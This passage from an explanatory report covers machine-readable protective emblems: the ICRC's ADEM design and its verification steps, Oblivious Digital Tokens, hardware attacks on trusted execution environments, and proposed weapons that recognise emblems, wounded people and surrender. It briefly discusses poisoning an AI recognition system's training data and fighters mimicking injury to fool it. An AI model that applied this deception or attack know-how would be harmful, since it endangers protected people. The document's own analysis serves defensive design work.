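A protected site or vehicle could also broadcast its status directly to the aircraft, so the warning would not depend on the chain of command. In Kunduz, a signed broadcast with the hospital's location could have warned the crew that they were watching the wrong building, if the aircraft had carried a working receiver. A similar broadcast might not have saved the WCK workers, because the brigade believed that Hamas had taken over the convoy, and a hijacked vehicle could go on broadcasting a valid signal.

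*The observer saw the sign but did not believe it.* If the account in Israel National News is right, this happened to the first ambulance near Rafah. Authentication can help most directly in such cases. Police cars may also use flashing blue lights. A signed statement from the Red Crescent would have distinguished the ambulance from a Hamas police car, if the troops could receive it. But the IDF says Hamas uses ambulances to move fighters and weapons, and even a genuine ambulance could carry them.

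*The observer saw the sign and ignored it.* Evidence from Earshot and Forensic Architecture suggests that this happened near Rafah, and WCK's description of a direct attack implies it too. No authentication scheme can stop someone who knows that a target is protected and fires anyway.

Authentication could still help investigators after an attack. A recording of the signed broadcast could show that a valid signal was being transmitted, but not that the attacker received it. Covert verification makes receipt harder to prove, because the defender has no evidence that anyone checked the signal. The attacker's equipment could keep a log, but investigators would depend on the attacker to preserve and release it, as they did for the gunship's footage from Kunduz.

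## The Red Cross digital emblem and the ADEM design

Someone who attacks a hospital's computers over the internet can't see the red cross on its roof. The attacker may see only a numerical address, which could belong to a patient database or to an army's supply system. A digital emblem would let the attacker tell the two apart. The ICRC is developing one based on a design called the Authentic Digital Emblem (ADEM), which uses digital signatures.

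Humanitarian organisations are already frequent targets. Swissinfo's *The Red Cross plans to extend its protection to cyberspace* (2026) describes a 2022 attack on ICRC servers that held personal data on more than 515,000 people. In May 2026 an attack on the World Food Programme exposed sensitive data about 600,000 households in Gaza. An emblem would not have blocked either intrusion. ICRC's *Towards a ‘digital emblem’* (2022) emphasises that the emblem is a sign of legal protection and that hospitals would still need ordinary cyber security.

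### From first studies to a prototype

The ICRC began exploring the technology with research institutions in 2020. Rodenhäuser and colleagues set out three options in the ICRC's 2022 report. One would attach a label to a domain name, such as a hospital's. Another would use part of an IP address to mark protected machines, according to TechRadar's *The Red Cross wants its emblem to protect vital technology during wartime*. The third was ADEM, which the computer scientists Felix Linker and David Basin had presented on the ICRC's blog in 2021. The ICRC consulted governments, outside experts and the wider Red Cross and Red Crescent Movement for almost four years before deciding to focus on ADEM.

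On 31 October 2024 the International Conference of the Red Cross and Red Crescent, which includes all 196 states party to the Geneva Conventions, adopted by consensus a resolution on digital threats. According to D'Cunha and Vignati, a legal and a technical adviser at the ICRC, the resolution encourages the ICRC to keep consulting on the development and possible use of a digital emblem. It did not create an emblem or oblige anyone to look for one. A few weeks later the Cybersecurity Tech Accord, a coalition of large technology companies, pledged to promote the emblem's adoption.

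In July 2025 a working group on digital emblems began work at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF). The ICRC also involves the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, because governments take part in it directly and can give a technical standard official standing.

The ICRC presented the prototype, developed with ETH Zurich, on 9 July 2026 at CERN in Geneva. Several national Red Cross societies had already tested it. La Télé's *CICR : phase d'opérationnalisation d'un emblème humanitaire numérique* (2026) quotes the ICRC's director-general, Pierre Krähenbühl, as saying that no recognised digital emblem yet exists. The project still has to settle who may certify that an organisation is humanitarian.

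In November the ICRC presented the project at an internet conference in Wuzhen, China. 王 and 张 (2026) report in *11项“携手构建网络空间命运共同体”精品案例发布 共建美好数字未来* that more than 160 technology companies support the project and that it moved to practical application in July. This does not mean general use, as Swissinfo expects testing and refinement to take several more years. At the end of 2026 the standards are unfinished, the cost is unknown, and states have not made the treaty change that would give the emblem legal force.

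### Requirements and their reasons

In the July 2026 version of the IETF group's requirements, Fainchtein and colleagues argue that armed forces will look for an emblem only if they are confident that the target can't fake one and that looking won't warn the target. Covert verification is therefore not enough on its own, because armed forces learn very little from checking an emblem that anyone can fake.

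The hospital must also be able to remove its emblem, because it may decide that the emblem attracts more attacks than it prevents. Fainchtein and colleagues say that nobody should be able to find out afterwards that the asset ever carried an emblem, so letting the emblem expire is not enough. Digital signatures make this hard, since anyone who saved a signed emblem has lasting evidence that it existed. The saved copy also remains valid until its expiry date, and the group lists the replay of removed emblems as a security concern. They accept imperfect removability, provided each design specifies when, and under what conditions, it is acceptable for someone to learn of a removed emblem.

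No central authority may control the emblem. D'Cunha and Vignati point out that no world office distributes the painted red cross either. The competent authority for each user decides when, where and how to display the emblem, and can respond to local dangers at once. A central office would also give hackers and governments a single target to attack or pressure. The drawback is that there is no single list of authorities that every army accepts.

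### How ADEM works

Linker (2026), in *ADEM Core Specification*, an IETF working draft from January, sets out the design. For a hospital, it works as follows.

1. *The hospital commits to a key.* It creates a root key, its main pair of private and public keys. It puts a fingerprint of the public key, a short value computed from it, into the security certificate of its website. These certificates go into public *certificate transparency logs*, which anyone can read and which are built so that nobody can quietly delete an entry. The hospital's web address serves as its identity.
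2. *The hospital endorses a working key.* With the root key it signs a statement that a second key may sign emblems. The computer that issues emblems every day then doesn't need to hold the root key.
3. *An authority endorses the hospital.* A health ministry, for example, signs a statement that the root key belongs to the hospital and that the hospital may issue emblems. It can restrict this to certain addresses and set a maximum lifetime for each emblem. Other states or humanitarian organisations can endorse the same key.
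4. *The hospital signs the emblem.* The emblem lists the protected assets by domain name or IP address, and gives the times when its validity starts and ends. Linker's sample emblem lasts about 31 days.
5. *The hospital sends out the emblem and its endorsements.* They can travel through the internet's directory of names or in simple network messages.
6. *The observer checks them.* The result shows how much the signatures establish.

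| Result | What the check has established |
|---|---|
| Unsigned | The emblem has no signature, so anyone could have written it |
| Invalid | A required check failed, for example because someone altered the emblem |
| Signed | The signatures fit together, but the observer has not confirmed which organisation holds the key |
| Organisational | The named organisation has publicly committed itself to the key |
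| Endorsed | Another organisation has vouched for that key |

The last three results each have an untrusted and a trusted version, which makes eight in all. A result is "trusted" if the observer already trusts the key used to make the relevant signature.

The draft is not entirely clear about how to treat the weakest results. Linker strongly advises against accepting a "signed, untrusted" emblem until the observer has authenticated the key in some other way. But under another rule in the draft, an emblem marks its asset as protected unless the result is "invalid", so even an unsigned emblem would count. Like a painted cross, an unsigned emblem is easy to fake but may be all that a hospital can manage in an emergency.

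### One server, checked step by step

Suppose a hospital with the web address hospital.example wants to protect a patient database at records.hospital.example. It issues an emblem valid from 1 to 15 March and signs it with a working key, $W$. The hospital has endorsed $W$ with its root key, $R$. The health ministry has used its own key, $M$, to endorse $R$ for all addresses under hospital.example and for emblems valid for up to 30 days. An enemy cyber unit that already trusts $M$ receives all three signed statements.

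The unit first checks the hospital's own signatures. It confirms that $W$ signed the emblem, that $R$ signed the endorsement of $W$, and that the endorsement has not expired. Neither of the hospital's keys is on the unit's list, so the result so far is "signed, untrusted".

It then finds the fingerprint of $R$ in a logged certificate for hospital.example. This shows that whoever controls that web address has committed to $R$, and raises the result to "organisational, untrusted". Controlling the address does not prove that its owner runs a hospital.

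The unit then turns to the ministry's endorsement. The signature is valid, the endorsement names $R$, and the database's address is one of those it covers. The emblem must also respect the maximum lifetime $w$:

$$t_{\text{end}} - t_{\text{start}} \le w.$$

Here the emblem lasts 14 days, within the 30-day limit. Since the unit trusts $M$, the result is "endorsed, trusted", and the unit also learns the name of the endorsing ministry.

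If the unit did not trust $M$, the same emblem would come out as "endorsed, untrusted". Other single changes have these effects:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| The ministry's endorsement does not arrive | Organisational, untrusted |
| No logged certificate contains the fingerprint of $R$ | Invalid |
| Someone changes the server's name in the signed emblem | Invalid |
| Someone removes the emblem's signature | Unsigned |

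The January draft gives two different results when a ministry's endorsement arrives but has expired and no other authority has endorsed the hospital. The numbered steps return "invalid", but according to an explanatory note, the emblem drops to the organisational level and still marks the server. The difference matters to a hospital that has lost contact with its ministry because of fighting, although its legal protection is the same either way.

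The example also assumed that an army would put an enemy ministry's key on its trusted list. Linker gives no firm rule for choosing trusted keys, but suggests that armed forces could use keys from their own state or its allies. However, the enemy will usually be the one that endorses a hospital on its side. An army may be sure that a key belongs to the enemy's health ministry and still doubt that the ministry is honest.

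The "untrusted" result is still useful, because the army learns who has vouched for the server, and the law allows a warring party to authorise its own medical services. An endorsement from a neutral state might persuade the army more easily, but that state would have to be willing to vouch for a server it may be unable to inspect.

### Public logs as evidence of misuse

Suppose an army runs a command system on a server that carries a hospital's emblem. An observer who has saved the emblem and its endorsements can tell from the signatures which keys signed them. The hospital can't plausibly claim that the root key was never its own, because a logged certificate for its web address contains the key's fingerprint. An organisation also can't show different root keys to different observers without leaving a trace in the logs. A ministry that signs endorsements under its own web address has to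 commit to its root keys in the same way.

The logs contain certificates but not emblems, so investigators would need a saved copy of the emblem. A signature identifies only the key, so a thief who steals the hospital's key can produce the same signatures. Linker recommends checking certificates against the revocation lists that browser makers distribute, which an observer can do offline. Investigators would also need other evidence of what the server was doing, because the emblem contains only the hospital's claim about it.

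The logs also make removal less complete. After a hospital withdraws every emblem, its log entry still shows that it once prepared to issue them, but not which servers it marked.

After an attack on a marked hospital, investigators may want to show that the attacker could have seen the emblem. Fainchtein and colleagues distinguish three levels of proof. The lowest is evidence that the emblem was available and verifiable at the time, the next that the attacker obtained it, and the highest that the attacker verified it. Attackers will use a design only if they can verify emblems covertly. This rules out the two higher levels, so such a design can offer only the lowest.

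### The 2023 security proofs

Linker and Basin published a full description of ADEM and a formal analysis of its security in 2023. For the analysis, they used Tamarin, a program that takes a mathematical model of a protocol and tries to prove a stated property or find an attack that breaks it. The adversary in such a model can read, block, alter and insert messages on the network, but can't forge a signature without the private key.

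Under these conditions, Linker and Basin concluded that ADEM achieves authentication, so an outsider can't make a false emblem pass as one from an honest, authorised organisation. They also concluded that it achieves accountability, meaning an authority that endorses a fraudulent issuer leaves evidence against itself. Their third requirement was covert inspection, which this report calls covert verification.

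The results apply to the protocol as modelled. They can't rule out programming errors in the prototype, or a contradiction in a later draft like the one about expired endorsements. They also don't help when a ministry endorses the wrong organisation by mistake, because its signature is still valid.

### Domain names and the standards group's open choices

The domain name system (DNS) translates names such as hospital.example into IP addresses. In a design based on DNS, the hospital adds the emblem to its DNS records as a label. This is simple, people can read the label, and an attacker can look it up without connecting to the hospital's server. But an unsigned label shows only that someone who controls the records put it there, not that a competent authority approved it. ADEM can keep the convenience of DNS by using it to deliver signed emblems.

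The operator of the hospital's name server can detect a directory lookup, although the query usually comes through an intermediary that serves many customers, which helps hide who sent it. Fainchtein and colleagues accept this kind of protection if the observer can hide in a large enough group. Each design must specify who could detect a check and under what conditions.

The IETF group's charter currently requires an emblem to identify its asset by a full domain name. That suits a website better than a hospital scanner that has only an IP address. The group acknowledges that protective emblems would benefit from other methods of discovery. ADEM already accepts IP addresses, including some that work only inside a local network.

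An ADEM emblem can identify what it protects by domain name or by network address, and either can include systems that are not entitled to protection. An emblem for a domain name applies to every address that the domain name system lists for that name, and to every program reachable at those addresses. If a hospital's cloud server shares an address with an arms manufacturer, the hospital may not issue an emblem for that address, because it would cover both. The hospital would first have to move its data to an address used only for protected purposes. Copying a genuine emblem does not change the address inside it, but an attacker who relays network traffic is harder to detect.

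The group has left other choices open:

- *Who receives an answer.* A standard can require servers to answer every request for an emblem, or let them choose. A hospital that chooses could hide its emblem from suspicious visitors, but an attacker who would have respected it might then also get no answer.
- *Whether all observers see the same emblem.* The group has not yet defined which data would have to match for two answers to count as consistent.
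- *Where trust comes from.* Individual standards may rely on website certificates, on DNS or on something else. The general architecture may not assume an internet connection, which matters for field hospitals.
- *How to mark objects without an address.* Later work could identify an object by the emblem's location, for example with a radio chip attached to it. The current charter does not allow this.

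### Does the emblem list soft targets?

Hospitals often have weak cyber defences and can't tolerate long interruptions, which makes them attractive to extortionists. An emblem that any computer can read might help such attackers find them. Fainchtein and colleagues acknowledge that showing an emblem may make an attack more likely. Armies face the same problem with painted crosses, and leave them off some front-line medical posts to keep the posts hidden.

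Laurent Gisel, who heads the ICRC's arms and conduct of hostilities unit, answered the objection in Swissinfo. He said that when states adopted the red cross in 1864, some people might have feared that marked ambulances would draw more fire, but "the opposite proved true". He said the ICRC had consulted states and cyber security experts and concluded that the digital emblem would be effective, though he added that "time will tell".

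Criminals have less reason than armies to respect the emblem. An army that spares enemy ambulances can hope the enemy will spare its own, but a ransomware gang has no hospitals to protect. Stéphane Duguin, who runs the Geneva foundation Protect.ngo, divides the attackers of humanitarian organisations into two groups: criminals who extort money from anyone, and states that object to an organisation's work or to the people it helps. He thinks the emblem is a good way to reduce the risk of targeted attacks during conflicts, but wants organisations to use other defences as well.

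How much an emblem reveals depends on the server. Anyone can find a hospital's public website without one. An emblem on an anonymous backup server reveals more, because attackers can learn from it that the machine holds something a hospital needs.

The balance can be written as a simple inequality. Let $R$ be the number of attacks a year by people who would spare the server if they saw a valid emblem, and $c$ the share of those attacks in which they check. Let $M$ be the number of attacks by people who would ignore the emblem, and $g$ the proportion by which it increases them. The emblem reduces the total number of attacks if

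$$cR > gM.$$

Suppose a hospital faces 10 attacks a year of the first kind and 100 of the second, and that attackers check for the emblem in half of the first group. The emblem then prevents 5 attacks. If it increases attacks of the second kind by 3 per cent, it adds 3 and the hospital faces fewer attacks overall, but a 10 per cent increase adds 10 and the hospital faces more. These numbers are invented, and an attack meant to disable a hospital may do far more harm than a failed extortion attempt. But the example shows why the ICRC's historical comparison can't settle the question for every server, and why a hospital needs to be able to remove its emblem.

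### Would automated attack software check?

An attack program may act against thousands of machines without a person looking at each one. Digital Watch's *Promoting the Digital Emblem* reports that audience members at a 2023 internet governance forum doubted that increasingly fast attack tools, some of them using AI, would pause to verify an emblem.

Speed is probably the smaller obstacle, because a computer can check a few signatures in a fraction of a second and repeat the check for every target. Microsoft's *Making humanitarian protection visible in cyberspace* argues that machine-readable signals become more important as cyber operations become more automated. Microsoft supports the project and sells services that could use the emblem, but the argument is reasonable, because a program that can't recognise a hospital from its network traffic could still read a signed statement.

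However, the program will check for the emblem only if its developers or operators want it to. Fainchtein and colleagues write that armed forces and armed groups in a conflict are obliged to check whether their targets bear an emblem. Other attackers may choose to respect it, but extortionists have little reason to add a check that would leave them with fewer victims.

The ICRC's July 2026 working paper *Preventing ICT Threats to Civilian Populations in Times of Armed Conflict* warns that some AI tools can now carry out complex tasks at every stage of a cyberattack, from reconnaissance to causing the damage. State operators and civilian hackers are both adopting them. The ICRC fears more indiscriminate attacks and more incidental harm to civilians, and asks states to consider whether existing law is sufficient or further limits are needed. The paper does not propose that AI tools check for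 digital emblems.

The ICRC's general guidance on military AI, *Frequently asked questions*, doesn't mention the emblem either, but it does say that opponents may deliberately deceive AI systems and that humans remain legally responsible for decisions to use force. An armed force that uses an AI agent, a program that chooses its own next steps, should therefore not leave checking the emblem to the agent's judgement. Ordinary software could verify the emblem separately and block any action against a marked address.

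The people who set up that software would still have to decide in advance what it does with an "endorsed, untrusted" result. If it ignores such emblems, it could attack most enemy hospitals, since few armies are likely to trust an enemy ministry's key. A safer rule would stop the attack and refer the case to a person, though this would cause some delay when the emblem is false. The software would also need a rule for servers without an emblem, which will include nearly all hospital servers for years to come.

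## Tying a digital emblem to one device: Oblivious Digital Tokens

ADEM's signatures show who issued an emblem, but not whether the marked machine is the one the issuer meant to protect. Linker's rule that issuers may mark only assets used solely for protected purposes works if a marked server's administrator is honest, but in a war the administrator may take orders from an army. *Oblivious Digital Tokens* (Liskij, Ding and colleagues, 2025) examines what an emblem would need to work without assuming an honest administrator. Co-author David Basin also co-designed ADEM.

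### Two sides that may both cheat

Their scenario has three parties. A neutral organisation, such as the ICRC, registers a device and installs the emblem system on it. An administrator then runs the device alongside other, unprotected machines. An attacker from the opposing side breaks into machines and is supposed to look for an emblem before doing damage. The administrator and the attacker are enemies, and either will abuse the emblem if that brings an advantage. The design must therefore have three properties:

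- *Binding integrity*: nobody can produce an emblem that makes an unprotected device look protected. The administrator has a reason to break this, because a military server that passes for a hospital's may escape attack.
- *Verification obliviousness*: nobody can detect that a check took place, not even the device itself or the neutral organisation. This is a strict form of covert verification. The administrator gains by breaking it too, since a detected check reveals an intruder.
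- *Security preservation*: a check gives the attacker no non-public information about the device, such as its secret keys or the programs it is running. Here the attacker has the incentive to cheat, by using the check as reconnaissance.

These properties are hard to achieve together. Evidence detailed enough to identify a single machine tends to reveal what is inside it, and an attacker who has to request that evidence tends to reveal that someone is looking for it.

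### A valid signature for the wrong machine

Suppose one administrator runs a hospital's patient database and an army's supply server. The emblem identifies the database by its network address. If the administrator reassigns that address to the supply server, the emblem's signature remains valid because nobody has altered the emblem.

Locking a signing key inside the database machine would prevent the administrator from copying it. But the administrator could still route the supply server's traffic through the database machine, much as a home router carries traffic for the phones and laptops behind it. An outsider would then be communicating with the supply server while receiving genuine signatures from the database machine.

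Names, addresses and keys are all labels, and the administrator controls how the network maps them to hardware. A signature proves that someone with the right key answered, but not where the key is.

*On the Root of Trust Identification Problem* (De Oliveira Nunes, Ding and Tsudik, 2020) gives a civilian example. The host of a confidential meeting wants proof that the guests' phones have their microphones off. Each phone has a secure component that can sign an accurate log. A dishonest guest can leave the microphone on and forward the host's request to an accomplice's phone elsewhere, whose microphone really is off. The host then receives a valid signature on a true statement about the wrong phone. The accomplice's secure component also works correctly, but it cannot detect which phone the host is looking at. Connecting the guest's phone to the host's by cable doesn't help, because malicious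 software on the guest's phone can still forward the request.

Ordinary Bluetooth devices have a related problem. In *Misbinding Attacks on Secure Device Pairing and Bootstrapping*, Sethi, Peltonen and Aura (2019) showed that a compromised device can make a user pair with a different device from the one in front of them. They attribute this to the lack of identifiers that the user can verify, not to a technical mistake in the protocols. The problem also occurs in cloud computing, where *PRA-TLS* (2026) proposes a way to detect valid evidence that comes from the wrong machine.

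De Oliveira Nunes and his colleagues proposed using a fingerprint as the challenge. A person touches the phone's sensor, and the phone's secure component must show that it has just read that finger, which an accomplice's phone far away cannot do. Other methods time the reply to check that the device is nearby. An attacker in another country can't touch the hospital's server or stand beside it. Both methods also need the device's open cooperation, which would expose the check.

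### What the token adds

Liskij and colleagues use a different reference point, a program that the attacker already has running on the target device. The attacker knows this program, so they need to determine whether the neutral organisation's emblem system is running on the same device.

The emblem system runs in a *trusted execution environment*, an isolated part of a processor that the operating system cannot read or alter. The hardware can also sign a report, called an *attestation*, of what is running there. The design uses Intel's SGX on computers and Arm's TrustZone on phones. The emblem system takes part whenever a program on the device opens a connection with TLS, the protocol that encrypts most web traffic.

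During each connection, it reads a few pieces of the connecting program's memory and condenses them into a number $w$, called a *witness*. The connection's secret key determines which pieces it reads, so the administrator can't prepare them in advance. To fake a witness for a program on another machine, the administrator would have to copy the program's entire memory beforehand or copy the right pieces during the reading. The hardware detects interruptions, which spoil the witness.

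The attacker works out the number $w'$ that its own program should produce. If the device simply sent $w$, an attacker could use it to test guesses about the memory at leisure. The two sides instead run a *private equality test*, which reveals only whether the numbers match. It uses a mathematical group in which raising a public element $g$ to a power is easy but recovering the power is practically impossible:

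1. The device sends a random element $u$.
2. The attacker chooses a secret number $s$ and sends $v = g^s u^{w'}$.
3. The device chooses a secret number $t$ and sends $y = g^t$ and $z = v^t u^{-wt}$.
4. The attacker checks whether $z = y^s$.

Substituting $v$ into $z$ gives

$$z = g^{st}\,u^{(w'-w)t}.$$

If the numbers match, the second factor is 1 and $z = g^{st} = y^s$. For example, with $s=3$ and $t=5$, both sides equal $g^{15}$. If $w'$ is too large by 2, an extra factor of $u^{10}$ remains and the check fails. The attacker can test only one guess per connection.

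To hide the check, the design sends these messages within an ordinary TLS connection. Every TLS server sends a random number at the start, and the attacker's server sends $v$ encoded to look just as random. The device sends every server a signed token, so its behaviour doesn't reveal which one is checking. The signature also covers a value derived from the connection's key, so a recorded token isn't valid in a later connection.

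In the example, routing the supply server's traffic through the database machine no longer works. The emblem system can measure only programs on the database machine, so it can't produce a matching witness for the attacker's program on the supply server.

### The evidence

The team proved binding with Tamarin, the program Linker and Basin had used to analyse ADEM. The administrator in the model controls the network, can compromise any device, and can interrupt the emblem system and alter what it reads. The proof shows that after a successful check, the neutral organisation has registered the device, the emblem system has measured the attacker's own program on it, and both ends share the same connection key. Liskij and colleagues report in their appendix that an ordinary laptop can recompute the proof within 30 minutes.

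The model assumes that the isolated hardware is secure and that the administrator can copy only a small part of a program's memory between machines. The paper defends the second assumption on the grounds that a program's memory can run to hundreds of megabytes and that the administrator, who doesn't know which program belongs to the attacker, would have to copy them all. This argument from practical difficulty is plausible, but Tamarin did not check it, and the experiments measured the prototype's speed, not its resistance to copying.

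A separate mathematical proof of covert verification shows that an administrator can't tell the attacker's message from an ordinary server's random number, even if the administrator has every secret in the isolated hardware. Breaking the hardware would therefore destroy binding but leave the check hidden. The proof doesn't cover the attacker's program, which the administrator might find by other means.

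For security preservation, Liskij and colleagues considered an attacker who could make a million checks and knew everything in a one-megabyte program's memory except a 256-bit key. They calculated that the attacker's chance of learning even a quarter of the key was about $2^{-59}$, or one in 576 quadrillion.

In tests on one laptop, each repeated 1,000 times, opening a connection took about 164 milliseconds with the emblem system and 20 without it. The attacker's server needed less than one extra millisecond per connection. Both ends ran on the same machine, so the figures include almost no network delay. A person opening a web page might barely notice the added time, but a program that opened 10,000 connections one after another would need an extra 24 minutes.

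Compatibility may be a bigger obstacle. The prototype sends its token in a type of TLS message that OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, no longer supports. This disrupted connections to servers using OpenSSL. Liskij and colleagues suggest restoring support for the message type or sending the token outside TLS.

The device also discloses its protected status to every server it contacts. The paper doesn't treat this as a leak, since protected devices belong to public institutions. But the disclosure makes the emblem harder to remove without a trace, because any server could keep the signed tokens it received.

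### Hardware in the administrator's hands

The design's most doubtful assumption is that the isolated hardware can keep secrets from the machine's owner. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) extracted attestation keys from fully updated Intel server processors, using physical access and equipment that cost less than $1,000. With those keys they could forge SGX attestations for software running without protection. The weakness is in the hardware that encrypts memory, and Intel has indicated that it cannot fix this by updating the processor's internal code. In its own announcement, *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel repeats that such physical attacks are outside the scope of its protection.

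The SGX version of the token relies on the same kind of attestation that Chuang and colleagues attacked, although they did not attack a digital emblem. A dishonest administrator has the physical access their attack required. The exclusion may be reasonable for a company renting a server in a guarded data centre, but it removes much of the protection when the suspect is in charge of the building.

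Liskij and colleagues built their prototype on a laptop with an older, consumer version of SGX. Sakurai (2026) notes in *TEE Anchor* that this version encrypted memory differently and so resisted this class of attack, but that it has been discontinued, partly for performance reasons. SGX is still available on server processors, which are vulnerable. Sakurai considers it unrealistic to wait for a hardware fix and proposes that organisations certify which machines they manage, so that a verifier can require a machine kept in a guarded place. This could help if the ICRC kept the servers in its own building, but it would achieve little if the certifying organisation were the one suspected of cheating.

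Restricting physical access to hardware doesn't always protect its secrets. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports a software-only attack that extracted a root secret from one generation of AMD server processors. The token doesn't use AMD's system, but the result is another reason not to assume that isolated hardware will stay secure.

### A check from inside the device

An attacker can verify the token only after getting a program onto the device, whereas a red cross on a roof is visible from outside. So the token might prevent damage, but it can't keep a law-abiding attacker out of a hospital's systems. Liskij and colleagues argue that this is unavoidable because a dishonest administrator controls everything an outsider can see. They acknowledge that many attackers can't get a program onto the device, and they suggest ADEM for a first check from outside, with both systems on the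 same device if necessary. The token's binding to the device also depends on the administrator not discovering the attacker's program.

The design excludes virtual machines in the cloud, where some hospitals keep their data, and devices that lack suitable isolated hardware. A server that never opens connections to the outside also couldn't deliver a token to a distant attacker.

The token also does not show what a registered device is used for. An administrator could run the army's supply software directly on the patient database's machine, and a check there would still succeed. The design makes it harder to extend one device's protection to another, but it relies on honest use of the protected device.

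A failed check doesn't show that a device is unprotected. The administrator may have blocked the token, the hardware may have malfunctioned, or the attacker may have predicted the program's memory incorrectly. The attacker can try again with a new connection. Liskij and colleagues leave open how an attacker could use the record of a check to prove afterwards that it had looked for an emblem.

### From servers to ambulances

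Storing a radio beacon's signing key in tamper-resistant hardware would make the key hard to copy, but someone could still move the whole beacon from an ambulance to an ammunition lorry, and its signatures would remain valid. Linker says in a requirements draft that it must be possible to associate an emblem with buildings, vehicles or containers, but a signature made with the beacon's key doesn't show which vehicle the beacon is attached to.

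The token's solution doesn't work for a drone, because the drone has no program of its own inside the ambulance to serve as a reference point. Its sensors can measure a signal's direction and, if the drone sends a query, how long the reply takes. Relaying a signal from a distant beacon adds delay, so a fast enough reply is evidence that the beacon is close. But sending a query means the verification is no longer covert, and a short distance alone can't distinguish an ambulance from the lorry beside it.

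Buildings are easier to authenticate because they stay at the coordinates given in a signed emblem. An ambulance has to report a new position as it moves, so an observer whose own sensors can't confirm that position again has to trust whoever controls the beacon.

Misuse of a machine-readable emblem may also be harder to discover than misuse of a painted one. *A Cross-Frequency Protective Emblem* (2023) notes that people can document a misused painted emblem with photographs, but a drone with limited communications might spare a target because of a machine-readable emblem without its operators ever finding out. Even if they found out, they might struggle to establish whether the emblem was justified.

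## Proposals for weapons that recognise emblems, the wounded and surrender

*A Cross-Frequency Protective Emblem*, the 2023 paper that warned about hidden misuse, proposes an emblem that weapons could read by radar, radio, infrared and visible light. Hinck, Schöttler and colleagues expanded the idea in *A next-generation protective emblem* (2024), with funding from the German defence ministry. Both papers describe a concept and report no working beacon, trained recognition model or field test.

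The proposal responds to weapons that strike so far from their launch point that the operator may never see the target. One example, the SMArt 155 artillery shell, searches an area about 150 metres in radius and attacks without human confirmation. It checks an object's shape, material and temperature against those of its intended targets, and two of the three must match. An armoured ambulance may well match, because armies often use the same model of vehicle for medics and combat troops. Hinck and colleagues show two British armoured vehicles, one used by engineers and one by medics, that differ mainly in a few small red crosses.

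### An emblem for several sensors

For a hospital or another fixed site, the exchange would work as follows.

1. The hospital constantly broadcasts a radar signal containing its position and a secure code.
2. The weapon works out its own position by GPS, then asks a database whether a protected site exists at the hospital's position and whether the code is authentic.
3. The weapon sends a query to a radio-frequency identification (RFID) tag at the hospital. This is a small chip that answers a reader by radio, like the tags used to track goods.
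4. When the tag answers, the weapon abandons the attack and leaves the protected zone.

The database check helps with binding, but it requires the weapon to have a correct GPS position and a working data link in the last moments of its flight. Hinck and colleagues suggest referring unclear cases to a person, which also requires a data link.

A missile may have little time to turn away. By one estimate, the first signal could reach it up to 30 seconds before impact, but the range of RFID tags varies from a few metres to several kilometres. If the tag responds only within 500 metres, a missile flying at 250 metres per second has two seconds to do so.

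The weapon also transmits during the exchange, so verification reveals its presence. Hinck and colleagues see an advantage in early contact, because people might have time to evacuate the building. But an impostor would get the same warning. They acknowledge that even a pause for human review would give the target time to defend itself and perhaps destroy the weapon. A false digital emblem could therefore be more useful to a fighter than a false painted one. Hinck and colleagues also foresee that an enemy could jam a hospital's signal and that an army could program its weapons to ignore it. The 2023 version adds that an army could switch the feature off and blame a software failure.

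One suggestion is to arrange a field hospital's tents or containers as a cross of fixed dimensions, which requires no transmission by the hospital. Some missiles navigate by comparing the height of the ground below with a stored map, and they could recognise this shape. However, anyone else could copy the arrangement.

### Certificates and revocation

Hinck and colleagues propose giving each emblem a digital certificate, like those that websites use, to prevent forgery. They also considered a blockchain, a shared record that many parties keep without a central office. They rejected it because they considered it complex and error-prone, and because software cannot settle a political dispute between enemies over who deserves an emblem. They prefer a neutral central authority and suggest the ICRC, but the requirements for the ICRC's own digital emblem rule out central control.

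A central authority could revoke a misused emblem, or even "all emblems used by an offending faction". Revoking all of a faction's emblems would punish hospitals that had no part in the misuse, because weapons would stop recognising them.

A standard certificate takes up one to two kilobytes. A passive RFID tag, which has no battery, holds about one kilobyte and a QR code about two, so the larger certificates would not fit on the tag and would leave no room in the QR code for the message they are meant to authenticate. Tags and printed codes would therefore need a smaller certificate. Size is less of a problem for radio, because sending two kilobytes in 30 seconds takes only about 530 bits per second, which is very slow by modern standards.

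### Recognising people who send no signal

Most people the law protects carry no transmitter or emblem. Hinck and colleagues want weapons to recognise them from daylight and thermal images using *pose estimation*, software that infers a person's posture from a picture. They would train the software on drone footage from recent wars, plus films, video games and artificial scenes, to distinguish people who are fighting or lying in wait from those who are injured or uninvolved.

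In the example drone images, wounded soldiers are hard to tell apart from soldiers hiding in an ambush because both may be lying still. Body temperature and the wider situation might help, but small drones and missiles have little computing power for weighing such evidence.

Hinck and colleagues also expect deception. An enemy could corrupt the training data, or find out which posture the software treats as a sign of injury and train fighters to adopt it. The proposed defence is to train the recognition network on deceptive images generated by a second network. This may help against altered images, but a fighter who pretends to be wounded does not alter the image. The software detects the posture correctly but wrongly infers an injury from it.

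### Tagging the weapons instead

Hinck and colleagues suggest the opposite approach for people on the move. Every portable weapon would carry an RFID tag on an internationally agreed frequency, and an autonomous weapon would treat anyone without a tag as protected.

This default is closer to the law than a rule that spares only people with an emblem. *Targeting people* (2019), a policy note by the British non-profit Article 36, explains that civilians are protected from direct attack except while they take a direct part in hostilities.

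Reversing the default also changes who bears the cost of a missing signal. Suppose 100 fighters and 900 protected people are in an area, and 5 per cent of all signals fail. A machine that attacks everyone without an emblem would expose 45 protected people to attack, even if all 900 had been given one. A machine that attacks only people with a tag would miss 5 fighters. If $q$ is the share of signals that fail, $N$ the number of protected people and $F$ the number of fighters, the costs are

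$$qN \text{ protected people exposed} \quad \text{or} \quad qF \text{ fighters spared}.$$

Jamming has the same effect on a larger scale. It endangers civilians under the first rule and disarms the attacker's weapon under the second.

The second rule has a serious weakness, however, because fighters have every reason to break tags that mark them as targets, whereas a hospital has good reason to keep its emblem working. American pilots in Vietnam switched off even the transponders that were supposed to protect them. Cryptography can verify that a tag is genuine, but it cannot detect that a fighter has removed one. If most fighters removed theirs, the weapon would find almost nobody to attack, and its owner would soon abandon the rule.

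A tag also marks a weapon, not the legal status of the person carrying it. Medics may carry light weapons for self-defence, and a wounded soldier may be lying on his rifle. Hinck and colleagues suggest that software could learn to tell active soldiers from injured, surrendering or retreating ones by how their tags move. They cite a study that used tags to detect unusual behaviour among elderly people at home, which is weak evidence that the method would work on a battlefield. An autonomous weapon would also still have to interpret behaviour, which tags were meant to avoid.

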